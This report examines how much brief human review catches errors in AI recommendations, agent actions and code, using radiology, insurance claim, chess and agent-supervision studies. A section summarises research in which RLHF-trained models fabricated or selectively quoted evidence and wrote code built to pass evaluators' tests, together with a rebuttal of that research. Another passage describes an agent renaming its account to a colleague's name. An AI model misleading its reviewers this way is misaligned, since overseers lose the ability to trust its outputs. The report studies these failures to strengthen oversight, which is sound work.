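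The main evidence against a link between speed and errors comes from real reports. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of reports with discrepancies and controls without them. CT reports with discrepancies took 25.8 minutes on average, and the controls took 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was significant, but the study covered only 27 CT examinations, and the times varied so widely that a difference of several minutes could have gone undetected. Difficult scans also take longer and lead to more mistakes, which could hide any harm from hurrying.

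Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* summarises a review by Muroff and Berlin, who object that many articles on the subject rest on a few radiologists reading a few scans. They accept that design for a pilot but not as a basis for claims about all radiology practices. A radiologist forced to read twice as fast will plausibly miss more, but these studies don't establish a safe reading time. High volume is also not always harmful. *Radiologist burnout* notes that radiologists can read screening images efficiently in uninterrupted batches, because the many normal images keep refreshing their memory of normal anatomy.

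### Less reading time with AI

AI can cut reading time without radiologists rushing. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index*, which covers research from 2015 to 2025, reports reductions of 17% to 91% in radiologists' reading time. It also reports interim results from MASAI, a large randomised trial of breast screening, in which one radiologist using AI found 20% more cancers than two radiologists without it.

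That is a good result for patients, but it doesn't show how well the radiologist caught the AI's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that two radiologists would find 75 of 100 cancers, and one radiologist with AI finds 90. If the AI flagged 88 by itself and the radiologist found two of the other 12, the radiologist caught 17% of the AI's misses. If the AI flagged 75 and the radiologist found 15 of the other 25, the radiologist caught 60%. The trial's headline figure would be the same in both cases, even though the human check added very little in the first.

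### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

These refusals began with a simple matching rule. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that justified it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software passed the claim to a doctor with a recommendation to refuse payment.

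Cigna replied that PxDx doesn't use artificial intelligence or machine learning, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. The review happens after treatment, and the patient's doctor can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a different code. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another.

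The average may reflect doctors signing off claims in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Cigna says the reviews are individual, but also that it sends doctors no more than 50 claims at once, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim comes to one minute for a full batch of 50. A doctor who spent a minute looking over each batch would have that average. So would a doctor who clicked through five batches in ten seconds each and spent just over five minutes on the sixth, or about six seconds per claim. The second doctor would have given five-sixths of the claims no real review. The average alone doesn't show which of these happened, or whether any particular claim got 1.2 seconds.

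The number of claims limits how long the average review could have taken, even without measured review times. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to ProPublica. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received less than ten seconds on average. At 1.2 seconds each, the claims would have taken about 40 hours in total, or an hour per working day.

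### What the doctors could have found

Ten seconds might be enough to compare two codes, but the software had already compared them. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patients' records. Cigna said they reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The software had already used most of that information, so checking it again could expose a software fault but would seldom show that a patient was an exception to its rule.

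Cigna refused to pay for a patient's $350 blood test as not medically necessary, though it had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified. A doctor who saw only the codes would not have learned this, however long the review took.

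A longer review would also have defeated the purpose of the system. Former executives said that the usual process for denying a claim, with review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. A careful review could easily have cost more than that.

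The number of wrong denials is unknown. Appeals are a poor guide because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look at the other 285,000 again. Some people would have paid a bill they didn't owe. Others would have had no bill to dispute, since Cigna says doctors in its network shouldn't charge patients for a denied claim.

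Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in California, Dale Drozd, dismissed their claim for benefits but let them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes the judge rejecting Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". His reasoning is similar to the distinction between verifying a decision and merely approving it, although he was interpreting a contract and had to assume that the patients' allegations were true.

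The court hasn't decided whether they are. Three of the six named plaintiffs lost standing to sue over PxDx after Cigna produced evidence that PxDx hadn't processed their claims. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for November 2027.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Experiments with radiologists show that even a review of a second or less can be useful. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes one by Kundel and Nodine in which experienced radiologists saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second. They noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.

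Later experiments found much the same with mammograms. In *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues showed radiologists each image for half a second, replaced it with a blank outline of the breast and asked them to rate how abnormal it had looked. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 39 readers, who each rated the same 160 images twice, at least a month apart. The cancers in these images were hard cases that one of two radiologists had missed in real screening.

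| What the radiologists saw for half a second | Sensitivity (d′) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Both breasts, one with cancer | 1.14 | Evans and colleagues |
| One breast with cancer | 1.16 | Evans and colleagues |
| The healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other | 0.59 | Evans and colleagues |
| A small patch of breast tissue without the tumour | 0.33 to 0.40 | Evans and colleagues |
| One breast with a cancer that one radiologist had missed | about 0.85 | Gandomkar and colleagues |

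The last figure is converted from the published results, which give the chance that a radiologist rates a random cancer image as more suspicious than a random normal one. That chance was 73% in the first round and 72% in the second. Guessing would give 50%.

The invented reviewer needs almost six seconds to reach the d′ of 1.1 that these experts reached in half a second. People without training score no better than chance on the same task, and *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found that giving them unlimited time doesn't help. Any minimum review time would therefore have to depend on who is reviewing and what they are looking at.

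A full reading is still much better. Evans and colleagues cite figures for North American screening, where radiologists miss 20% to 30% of cancers and call back about 10% of women for further tests. Those rates imply a d′ of 1.8 to 2.1. The comparison is rough, because the images and conditions differ, but it suggests that experts reach more than half of their full sensitivity in the first half second. Under the square-root law, they would reach full sensitivity within two seconds. In practice, radiologists take far longer, probably because they have to search the image for small signs.

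### What a glimpse can't do

The first impression seems to come from the overall texture of the tissue, which would explain why radiologists can sense something wrong even when they see only the healthy breast or a patch without the tumour. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, found that radiologists could detect such a signal even in mammograms taken before the cancer was visible.

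For the same reason, a glimpse doesn't reveal where the cancer is. Evans and colleagues asked radiologists to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast. When they had seen both breasts of the same woman, they marked the right place 21% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance. They were no more accurate when they were more confident. After only a glimpse, a radiologist could say that an image looked bad, but couldn't say where to take a biopsy or give a reason to overrule a machine.

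Readers who only glimpse an image are also much better at flagging possible cancers than at ruling cancer out. Gandomkar and colleagues used equal numbers of four kinds of image: cancers, normal images, and two kinds taken from women who later developed cancer. Among the 20 images that each reader found most suspicious, 11 on average showed cancer and two were normal. Among the 20 least suspicious, four were normal and five showed cancer, as many as would be expected in 20 images picked at random.

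This matters for approvals because the formulas used so far assume that evidence supports approval as well as it supports rejection. With a d′ of 0.85, they predict roughly two cancers and eight normal images among the 20 least suspicious. An approval after a glimpse may therefore be even less reliable than the formulas predict.

Most radiologists also can't rely on getting the same impression twice. Only 13 of the 39 readers agreed with their own earlier ratings well enough to meet the usual minimum standard for reliability (a correlation of 0.6). But the average ratings across all 39 were almost identical in the two rounds, with a correlation of 0.96. Much of the unreliability is evidently noise that averages out, as in the model of people who pool their evidence.

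### How often would a glimpse overrule a reliable AI?

The radiologists in these experiments did not see an AI's recommendation, but the prior-odds formula gives an estimate of how often a reviewer with a d′ of 1.1 should overrule one.

| AI's error rate (illustrative) | A missed error costs | Catch rate | False override rate | Overruled, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | the same as a false override | 24% | 3.5% | 76 |
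| 5% | the same as a false override | 1.7% | 0.06% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 20 times as much | 72% | 31% | 328 |
| 0.1% | 200 times as much | 18% | 2.2% | 22 |

If an AI is right 95% of the time, and overturning a correct recommendation is as bad as approving a wrong one, a reviewer who only glimpses each case would overturn about one recommendation in 700 and catch one error in 60. The error rate among approved recommendations would fall only from 5% to 4.9%.

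The last row is closer to cancer screening. Evans and colleagues put the prevalence of cancer at about three women in 1,000. If an AI found two of those three cancers, about one in 1,000 of the mammograms it cleared would contain a missed cancer. Even if missing a cancer were 200 times as bad as a needless recall, a reviewer who got only a glimpse of each cleared mammogram would catch fewer than one in five of the missed cancers, with about 120 needless recalls for each one caught. If the cancers the AI missed were as hard to sense as those that one radiologist had missed (a d′ of 0.85), the catch rate would fall to 7%.

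A quick impression could still be useful as one piece of evidence among several. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* compared 19 radiologists' half-second ratings of 60 cases with their ordinary readings of the same cases. It concluded that first impressions contain information that detailed inspection, whether by people or machines, doesn't capture. Averaging several radiologists' quick suspicion scores and combining the result with the AI's score could help decide which images should get a second full reading.

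## Can people check code, plans and other long outputs in short reviews?

A reviewer checking a long output may run out of time before seeing the part that matters. To check a 300-line change to a computer program, the reviewer has to read it, look up what other parts of the program require, and perhaps run a test. By contrast, a radiologist can take in a whole mammogram in half a second, and in the laboratory tasks behind the diffusion model, nearly all the evidence is in view from the start.

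### Where the diffusion model's assumptions fail

*Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) lists four assumptions behind the diffusion model: evidence builds up continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant while the person decides, and decisions take less than 1.5 seconds on average.

The time limit seems the least important of these. Theisen and colleagues cite studies in which the model fitted well and gave valid estimates for tasks lasting up to several seconds. *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students* applies a version of the model to ability tests and a mock exam, in which students chose between a correct and an incorrect answer.

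The other three assumptions fail when someone reviews a long output. Evidence in code arrives unevenly. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from 80 harmless lines and then reach one line that determines the verdict. The work also has several stages. The reviewer decides where to look, reads, perhaps runs a test and then interprets the result, and extra time at one stage doesn't fix a mistake at another. The drift rate changes too, because evidence builds up faster in the crucial passage than in a routine one.

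A constant drift rate is a poor assumption even for some short laboratory tasks. *The common factor of executive functions* explains that the standard model can't reproduce results from conflict tasks, where a misleading feature competes with the right answer. People's errors in these tasks are faster than their correct answers, so psychologists have built models in which the drift rate changes during the decision. The drift rate could also change during a code review if the reviewer reads a confident summary before the faulty code.

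The tutorial *Assessing cognitive processes with diffusion model analyses* advises researchers to check that the diffusion model's assumptions hold before using it on a new kind of task. They clearly don't hold for a review that lasts minutes and involves reading and searching, so a cruder calculation is safer.

### How much of a 300-line change can a reviewer read?

A reviewer can't notice an error in a line they haven't read. If they read *v* lines a minute for *T* minutes, and the change has *L* lines, the share they see is at most

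q = vT/L

with a maximum of 1. Suppose the error is on a single line, equally likely to be anywhere, and the reviewer overrides only after seeing it. The catch rate then can't exceed q, however skilled the reviewer is.

The table applies this to a 300-line change. Two seconds a line is an assumed speed for reading without stopping to think. The slower speeds are closer to those software engineers discuss for careful inspection.

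| Review time (illustrative) | Share seen at 2 seconds a line | At 450 lines an hour | At 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 minute | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 13% | 6% |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 25% | 11% |
| 40 minutes | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 90 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even the fastest of these readers sees only 30 lines in one minute and can catch at most 10% of such errors. If 5% of changes contained one, at least 4.5% of the approved changes would still contain one. Under the square-root law without a ceiling, the invented reviewer would be right 97% of the time after the same minute. Applying that law to a long document can therefore greatly overstate a reviewer's accuracy.

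Real reviewers can beat this limit because they don't choose lines at random. Someone who knows the program may go straight to the part that handles payments. If errors were three times as common there as elsewhere in the change, those 30 lines would contain about 25% of the errors instead of 10%. A test can also expose an error in a line that nobody has read.

Other errors are harder to catch than the limit implies. If line 20 produces an amount in dollars and line 250 treats it as cents, the reviewer has to see both lines to notice the error. Someone who read a random half of the change would see both only about a quarter of the time. If the agent left out a safety check that the task required, the change has no faulty line for the reviewer to find.

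Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied how to find errors by reading code. *Design and Code Inspections* (1976) reports that formally inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code checked in less formal walk-throughs. Inspecting the design saved 94 programmer hours per thousand lines, and inspecting the code saved another 51. A third inspection, after the first tests, took 20 hours more than it saved.

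Later work focused on the pace of inspection. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, used data from several hundred inspections and later testing to relate effort per thousand lines of code to how well an inspection worked. Engineers used the model to set guidelines for preparation time and lines inspected per hour.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines. It recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once. In 87% of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. At 450 lines an hour, a 300-line change takes 40 minutes to review.

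These figures don't measure the share of defects that reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many they missed. Large changes may contain fewer defects per line to begin with, for instance when they mostly move existing code, and reviewers may speed up because the code is clean. The figures support reading slowly, but they don't show how many more defects a particular reviewer would find by slowing down.

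### Why slower chess moves are worse

The same problem affects any record in which people choose their own pace. Chess is a good place to study it, because players have to ration their time and a computer can grade every move.

*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional chess games. It excluded each player's first 15 moves, since players usually memorise their openings. Each player had at least two hours, or about two minutes a move in a 60-move game. A chess program much stronger than the world champion identified the best move in each position.

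When the researchers compared moves by the same player in the same game, each extra minute of thought went with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move. Slower moves also tended to fall further short of the best move.

The players took longer when the position was more complex and when the two best moves were close in value, and they found fewer of the best moves there, so the result doesn't mean that they would have done better by hurrying. After the researchers allowed for difficulty and the time left on the clock, the drop per minute shrank to 1.6 points. Some of the remaining drop may also reflect difficulty, because what makes a position hard for a person isn't always what makes it hard for a computer.

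Slower moves can be worse on average even when extra time always helps, because players spend longer on harder positions. Suppose a player finds the best move in an easy position 80% of the time after one minute and 85% after five. In a hard position, the figures are 30% and 50%. If the player sensibly spends one minute on easy positions and five on hard ones, their one-minute moves will be best 80% of the time and their five-minute moves only 50%. But if a tournament limited every move to one minute, their success in hard positions would fall from 50% to 30%.

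If the strength of the evidence varies from case to case, the diffusion model predicts this pattern, as it does for slow approvals in an audit log. Sunde and colleagues argue that their results fit this version of the model and extend it from choices between snacks to decisions that take minutes.

Their data also hint that time pressure harms play. Among moves that took the same time, those made with more time left on the clock were slightly better. An extra 30 minutes on the clock was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the chance of playing the best move. The researchers suggest that players with more time left may feel less stress. They also cite earlier studies in which extra thinking time improved play.

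### Checking an agent's finished work

Studies of people supervising AI agents are closer to the task itself, but they are small. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose interface helped people find errors faster without making them more accurate, ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, people asked a web-browsing agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

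In the second study, people judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short account linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Reviews with the checklist also took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer, compared with six and a half for each of the others. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked sensible.

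The third study compared the agent's usual log with a new interface built around the checklist. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a reminder after five minutes. Accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new interface. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The entire difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected when using the log.

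The new interface cut the average time to catch an error from 271 seconds to 230. It also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average confidence of 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the log. Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Few people would do this at work.

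With the log, people had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 after almost four minutes per answer, while the invented reviewer reaches 1.5 in ten seconds. The estimate for people comes from only 48 judgements, but it shows that the illustrative times in the earlier tables apply poorly to work of this kind.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where such checks go wrong by having 36 people use a coding agent to write short Python programs, with no deadline. Each person had two tasks in which the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that passing these tests didn't guarantee correct code.

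People fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each check got.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent delivered code with a hidden defect | 71 | – |
| The person checked something specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
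| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The person fixed it | 26 | 87% |

People fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The biggest loss by far came at the first step, when people had to decide what to check. In one task, the agent's code for totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example and testing a cancelled charge both failed to reveal the defect. A test with a charge and an equal refund exposed it at once, because the total should have been zero.

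A model with a single stage fits such work badly because someone who has run the wrong test can study its result for an hour without learning anything about the defect. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the refund task, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This is the opposite of the chess result, but it doesn't prove that time helps either, because people who found a defect also had to fix it. Time spent not typing may be a better sign of careful work, since people may have been reading or thinking. It made up 62% of the time on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 43% on tasks where they missed it.

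Before the second half of the experiment, participants saw how their first three programs had done. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so it didn't reflect how well they were checking.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, since only six people contributed to the second figure. Dissanayake and colleagues also don't report how often people wrongly rejected correct code, so readers can't calculate people's sensitivity to defects.

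AI agents can work for hours, and a reviewer short of time may look only at the end of the record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found that the original mistake typically came 18% of the way through. The visible failure typically followed two-thirds of a run later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it.

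An agent in a simulated company needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only those turns would have seen an agent waiting for a slow colleague. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, so a reviewer who knew to check those two could have found the problem quickly.

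A language model annotated the runs in this study, reading each one once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had labelled earlier, the model placed the origin before the step they had marked as decisive, although the two labels don't measure quite the same thing.

### Short prompts and long plans

Reading time is less of a limit for permission prompts, because a person can read most single commands in a few seconds. People still miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the 13.6% catch rate given at the start of this report. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers refused it.

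Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this sort of decline as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

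The earlier sensitivity estimate of 0.8 combined two different groups, because the 97% approval rate comes from ordinary users and the catch rates come from the testers. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, an approval reduced the risk that a command was dangerous by about 14% early in a session, but by only 2% after 50 prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report how long the testers took to approve commands, so it is unclear whether they read them at all. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have had little consequence for them. The company published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Many users had already stopped reviewing each command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

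People seem to review plans more closely than permission prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, even though a plan usually takes longer to read. A user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch bad plans. But it suggests that people don't approve everything an agent shows them by reflex.

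*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, supports this. The most common type of user kept the same goal and meticulously corrected the agent's output, even in "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave nearly all the coding to the agent. These users noticed a lot that they disliked, but the sessions don't show how many hidden defects they missed.

### When an output is good at passing review

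The calculations for the invented reviewer mostly assume that evidence will, on average, move the reviewer's beliefs towards the truth. This assumption can fail if the process that produced an output favoured whatever gets past a reviewer.

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer's quick test catches 12 of the 20. The reviewer approves the other 88, of which eight, or about 9%, are wrong. Now suppose the agent runs the same test itself and rewrites each failed program until it passes. If the rewritten programs are as likely to be right as those that passed the first time, about 9% of the programs the reviewer approves will still be wrong, but the human review will add nothing because every program already passes the test.

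Training could make errors harder to catch by favouring those that people find convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model to predict the ratings.

In one task, evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. At 250 words a minute, reading that much would take 15 minutes, so evaluators could read only a fifth of it. They also had the model's argument for its answer, which could influence what part they read.

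In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run tests on it. In a pilot, people had mostly tried a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model in training for passing the two simplest ones.

After training, the models were hardly more likely to answer correctly, but evaluators approved their answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. The share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35% in one version of the passage task and from 53% to 30% in another, which used different ratings in training. For programs, it fell by 18 points. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, and they wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' tests.

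In the diffusion model, an output like this can reverse the drift. Suppose the honest evidence moves the invented reviewer towards overriding at 0.25 units a second, while a persuasive argument moves them towards approval at 0.35. With no initial leaning, this reviewer would catch 38% of the errors after 10 seconds, 30% after 30 seconds and 22% after a minute. Extra time would make the review worse as long as the reviewer spent it on the AI's argument. Wen and colleagues used only one time limit for each task, so their experiment doesn't show whether extra time had this effect.

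In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original study's training code. They argue that these bugs made the setup unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

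Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising a model for human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people. The original evaluators did approve more wrong answers after the model's training. Their mistakes show that a short review can fail badly when an output suits the reviewer's habits, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such outputs.

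## What can keep review useful when time is short?

An organisation that can't review every case carefully can still change how its reviewers spend their time. It can give them evidence that is quicker to check, hide the AI's answer until they have formed a view, delay actions until someone has looked at them, or review fewer cases for longer. In the diffusion model, evidence that is quicker to check raises the drift rate, hiding the AI's answer removes a bias towards approval, and the other two changes increase the time for each review.

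### Evidence that is quick to check

Doubling the drift rate helps the hypothetical reviewer as much as quadrupling the time spent weighing evidence. A five-second review then becomes as accurate as a 17-second review at the original drift rate. As an illustration, if the AI is right 95% of the time and wrongly accepting a decision is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the share of AI errors caught in five seconds rises from 0.7% to 32%.

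A report can speed up checking by showing each figure next to the line of the accounts it came from, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. An explanation of the AI's reasoning may not have this effect. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from a machine-learning system. When the advice was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate, so the explanation evidently didn't help them see the error.

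Software can also do part of the checking, which leaves the reviewer fewer questions to answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 security flaws the organisers had planted in software. However, an AI checker that shares training data or a base model with the AI that wrote the code may miss the same flaws. Ghanem therefore recommends adding other kinds of tools, such as fixed-rule analysers and mathematical proofs, for the faults they cover. People would still decide what the software should do, answer for the result and be able to stop the process.

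### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers form a view before they see the AI's recommendation, the recommendation can't bias that view. In the earlier illustration, an initial leaning towards approval cut the catch rate in a five-second review from 69% to 50%, so hiding the recommendation at first could matter most in short reviews.

In the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, hurried people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation followed 44% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% for those who saw the recommendation with the puzzle. Those who answered first also took longer, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement.

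People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can still abandon a right one. In the face-matching experiment, everyone answered first, but when the system wrongly disagreed with their right answers, they abandoned about 40% of them.

A quick first answer can be useful even if it is too unreliable to decide the case. After five seconds, the invented reviewer with no leaning would disagree with 69% of wrong recommendations and 31% of correct ones. If 50 out of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the reviewer would disagree with about 328, including 35 of the wrong ones. An organisation could give only those 328 a second, longer look, which would cover more than two-thirds of the errors by reviewing a third of the cases.

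### Delays and reversible actions

Reviewers have more time if an action can be delayed or undone. A bank can hold a payment for an hour, and a coding agent can work on a copy of a database instead of the original. Ghanem includes reversibility and urgency among five criteria for deciding how much an AI system may do by itself. The others are how serious the consequences are, how easy the result is to verify, and whether an attacker might interfere.

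A longer review window helps with bursts of work but not with a permanent overload. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 requests in ten minutes and then none for fifty. If each action can wait an hour, the reviewer can spend about 36 seconds on each request instead of six. But if ten requests arrive every minute all day, the reviewer has an average of six seconds for each, however long each one can wait.

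A forced delay sets a minimum time before a person can answer or see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested one in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people making decisions about nutrition. Some waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, some had to answer first, and some saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. Together, these three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people rated the most effective designs worst. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so a forced delay may help least with the reviewers who are least inclined to check.

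A delay can't make a reviewer pay attention. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver, whose only job was to supervise the car, was watching a television show.

### More time for fewer cases

When there is too little time for everything, someone has to decide which cases get it. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, used the diffusion model to make that decision. In their design, a drone flies between several regions and collects evidence, and a human operator judges whether anything unusual is happening in each. The cases wait in a queue and lose value as they wait, so each second spent on one case has a cost for all the others. Software suggests how long the operator should spend on each case. If all cases lose value at the same rate, it looks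 for the time *t* that gives the highest

reward = w × accuracy after t seconds − c × n × t

Here w is the importance of the case, c is the value a waiting case loses each second, and n is the average number of cases in the queue during the review, including the one being reviewed.

Accuracy in this formula comes from the diffusion model for someone who must answer at a set time. Srivastava and colleagues describe the resulting curve as S-shaped, meaning accuracy rises slowly, then faster, then slowly again. The invented reviewer's curve has this shape when the AI is reliable.

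The shape of the curve has a surprising consequence. Suppose that preventing a mistake is worth 1 unit, that each waiting case loses 0.0001 units a second, and that the AI is right 95% of the time. With seven cases in the queue, the invented reviewer should spend 38 seconds on the next one. With eight, the reviewer should approve it unread, because no length of review would make up for the delay to the others. A five-second review is never the best choice, whatever the length of the queue. (These figures are illustrations and treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad.)

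The surveillance system has two advantages that most reviewers of AI recommendations lack. It assumes that the operator never starts by thinking a region is probably normal, so early evidence can change the verdict. It also returns to the same regions, more often to those that seem suspicious, and combines the operator's verdicts over time. Several hurried judgements can add up to a reliable one this way, whereas an AI recommendation usually gets only one review.

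### Five minutes for sixty cases

Suppose the invented reviewer has five minutes for 60 recommendations, of which three are wrong on average. The reviewer could spend five seconds on each, or spend 30 seconds on each of ten and approve the rest unread. The reviewer could pick the ten at random or use a risk score. In this example, the ten cases with the highest risk scores contain half of the errors, so on average 15% of those cases are wrong, and the reviewer knows this.

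| Use of the five minutes (illustrative, equal costs) | Errors caught, of 3 | Correct recommendations overridden, of 57 | Mistakes prevented on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds on each of the 60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 |
| 30 seconds on each of 10 random cases | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 30 seconds on each of 10 cases chosen by risk | 1.14 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

In the same five minutes, a reviewer catches about four times as many errors when cases are chosen by risk score as when they are chosen at random. Most of the gain comes from the reviewer seeing three times as many errors. The rest comes from the reviewer being more suspicious of these cases, which raises the catch rate from 60% to 76%.

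A short look at every case can be better than a longer look at a few when missed errors are much worse than false overrides. If each false override counts as 1 and each missed error as 20, spending five seconds on every case leaves an average loss of 36, while spending thirty seconds on ten random cases leaves about 50. Using the risk score to pick the ten riskiest cases lowers that loss to 33, but a reviewer who spent five seconds on every case and took the score into account would do slightly better, at 30.

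The simplest risk score is the AI's own confidence. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* by giving people more time for cases where the AI was less confident. When people also received an explanation of its confidence, they relied on it less and performed better when its answer was wrong and its confidence low.

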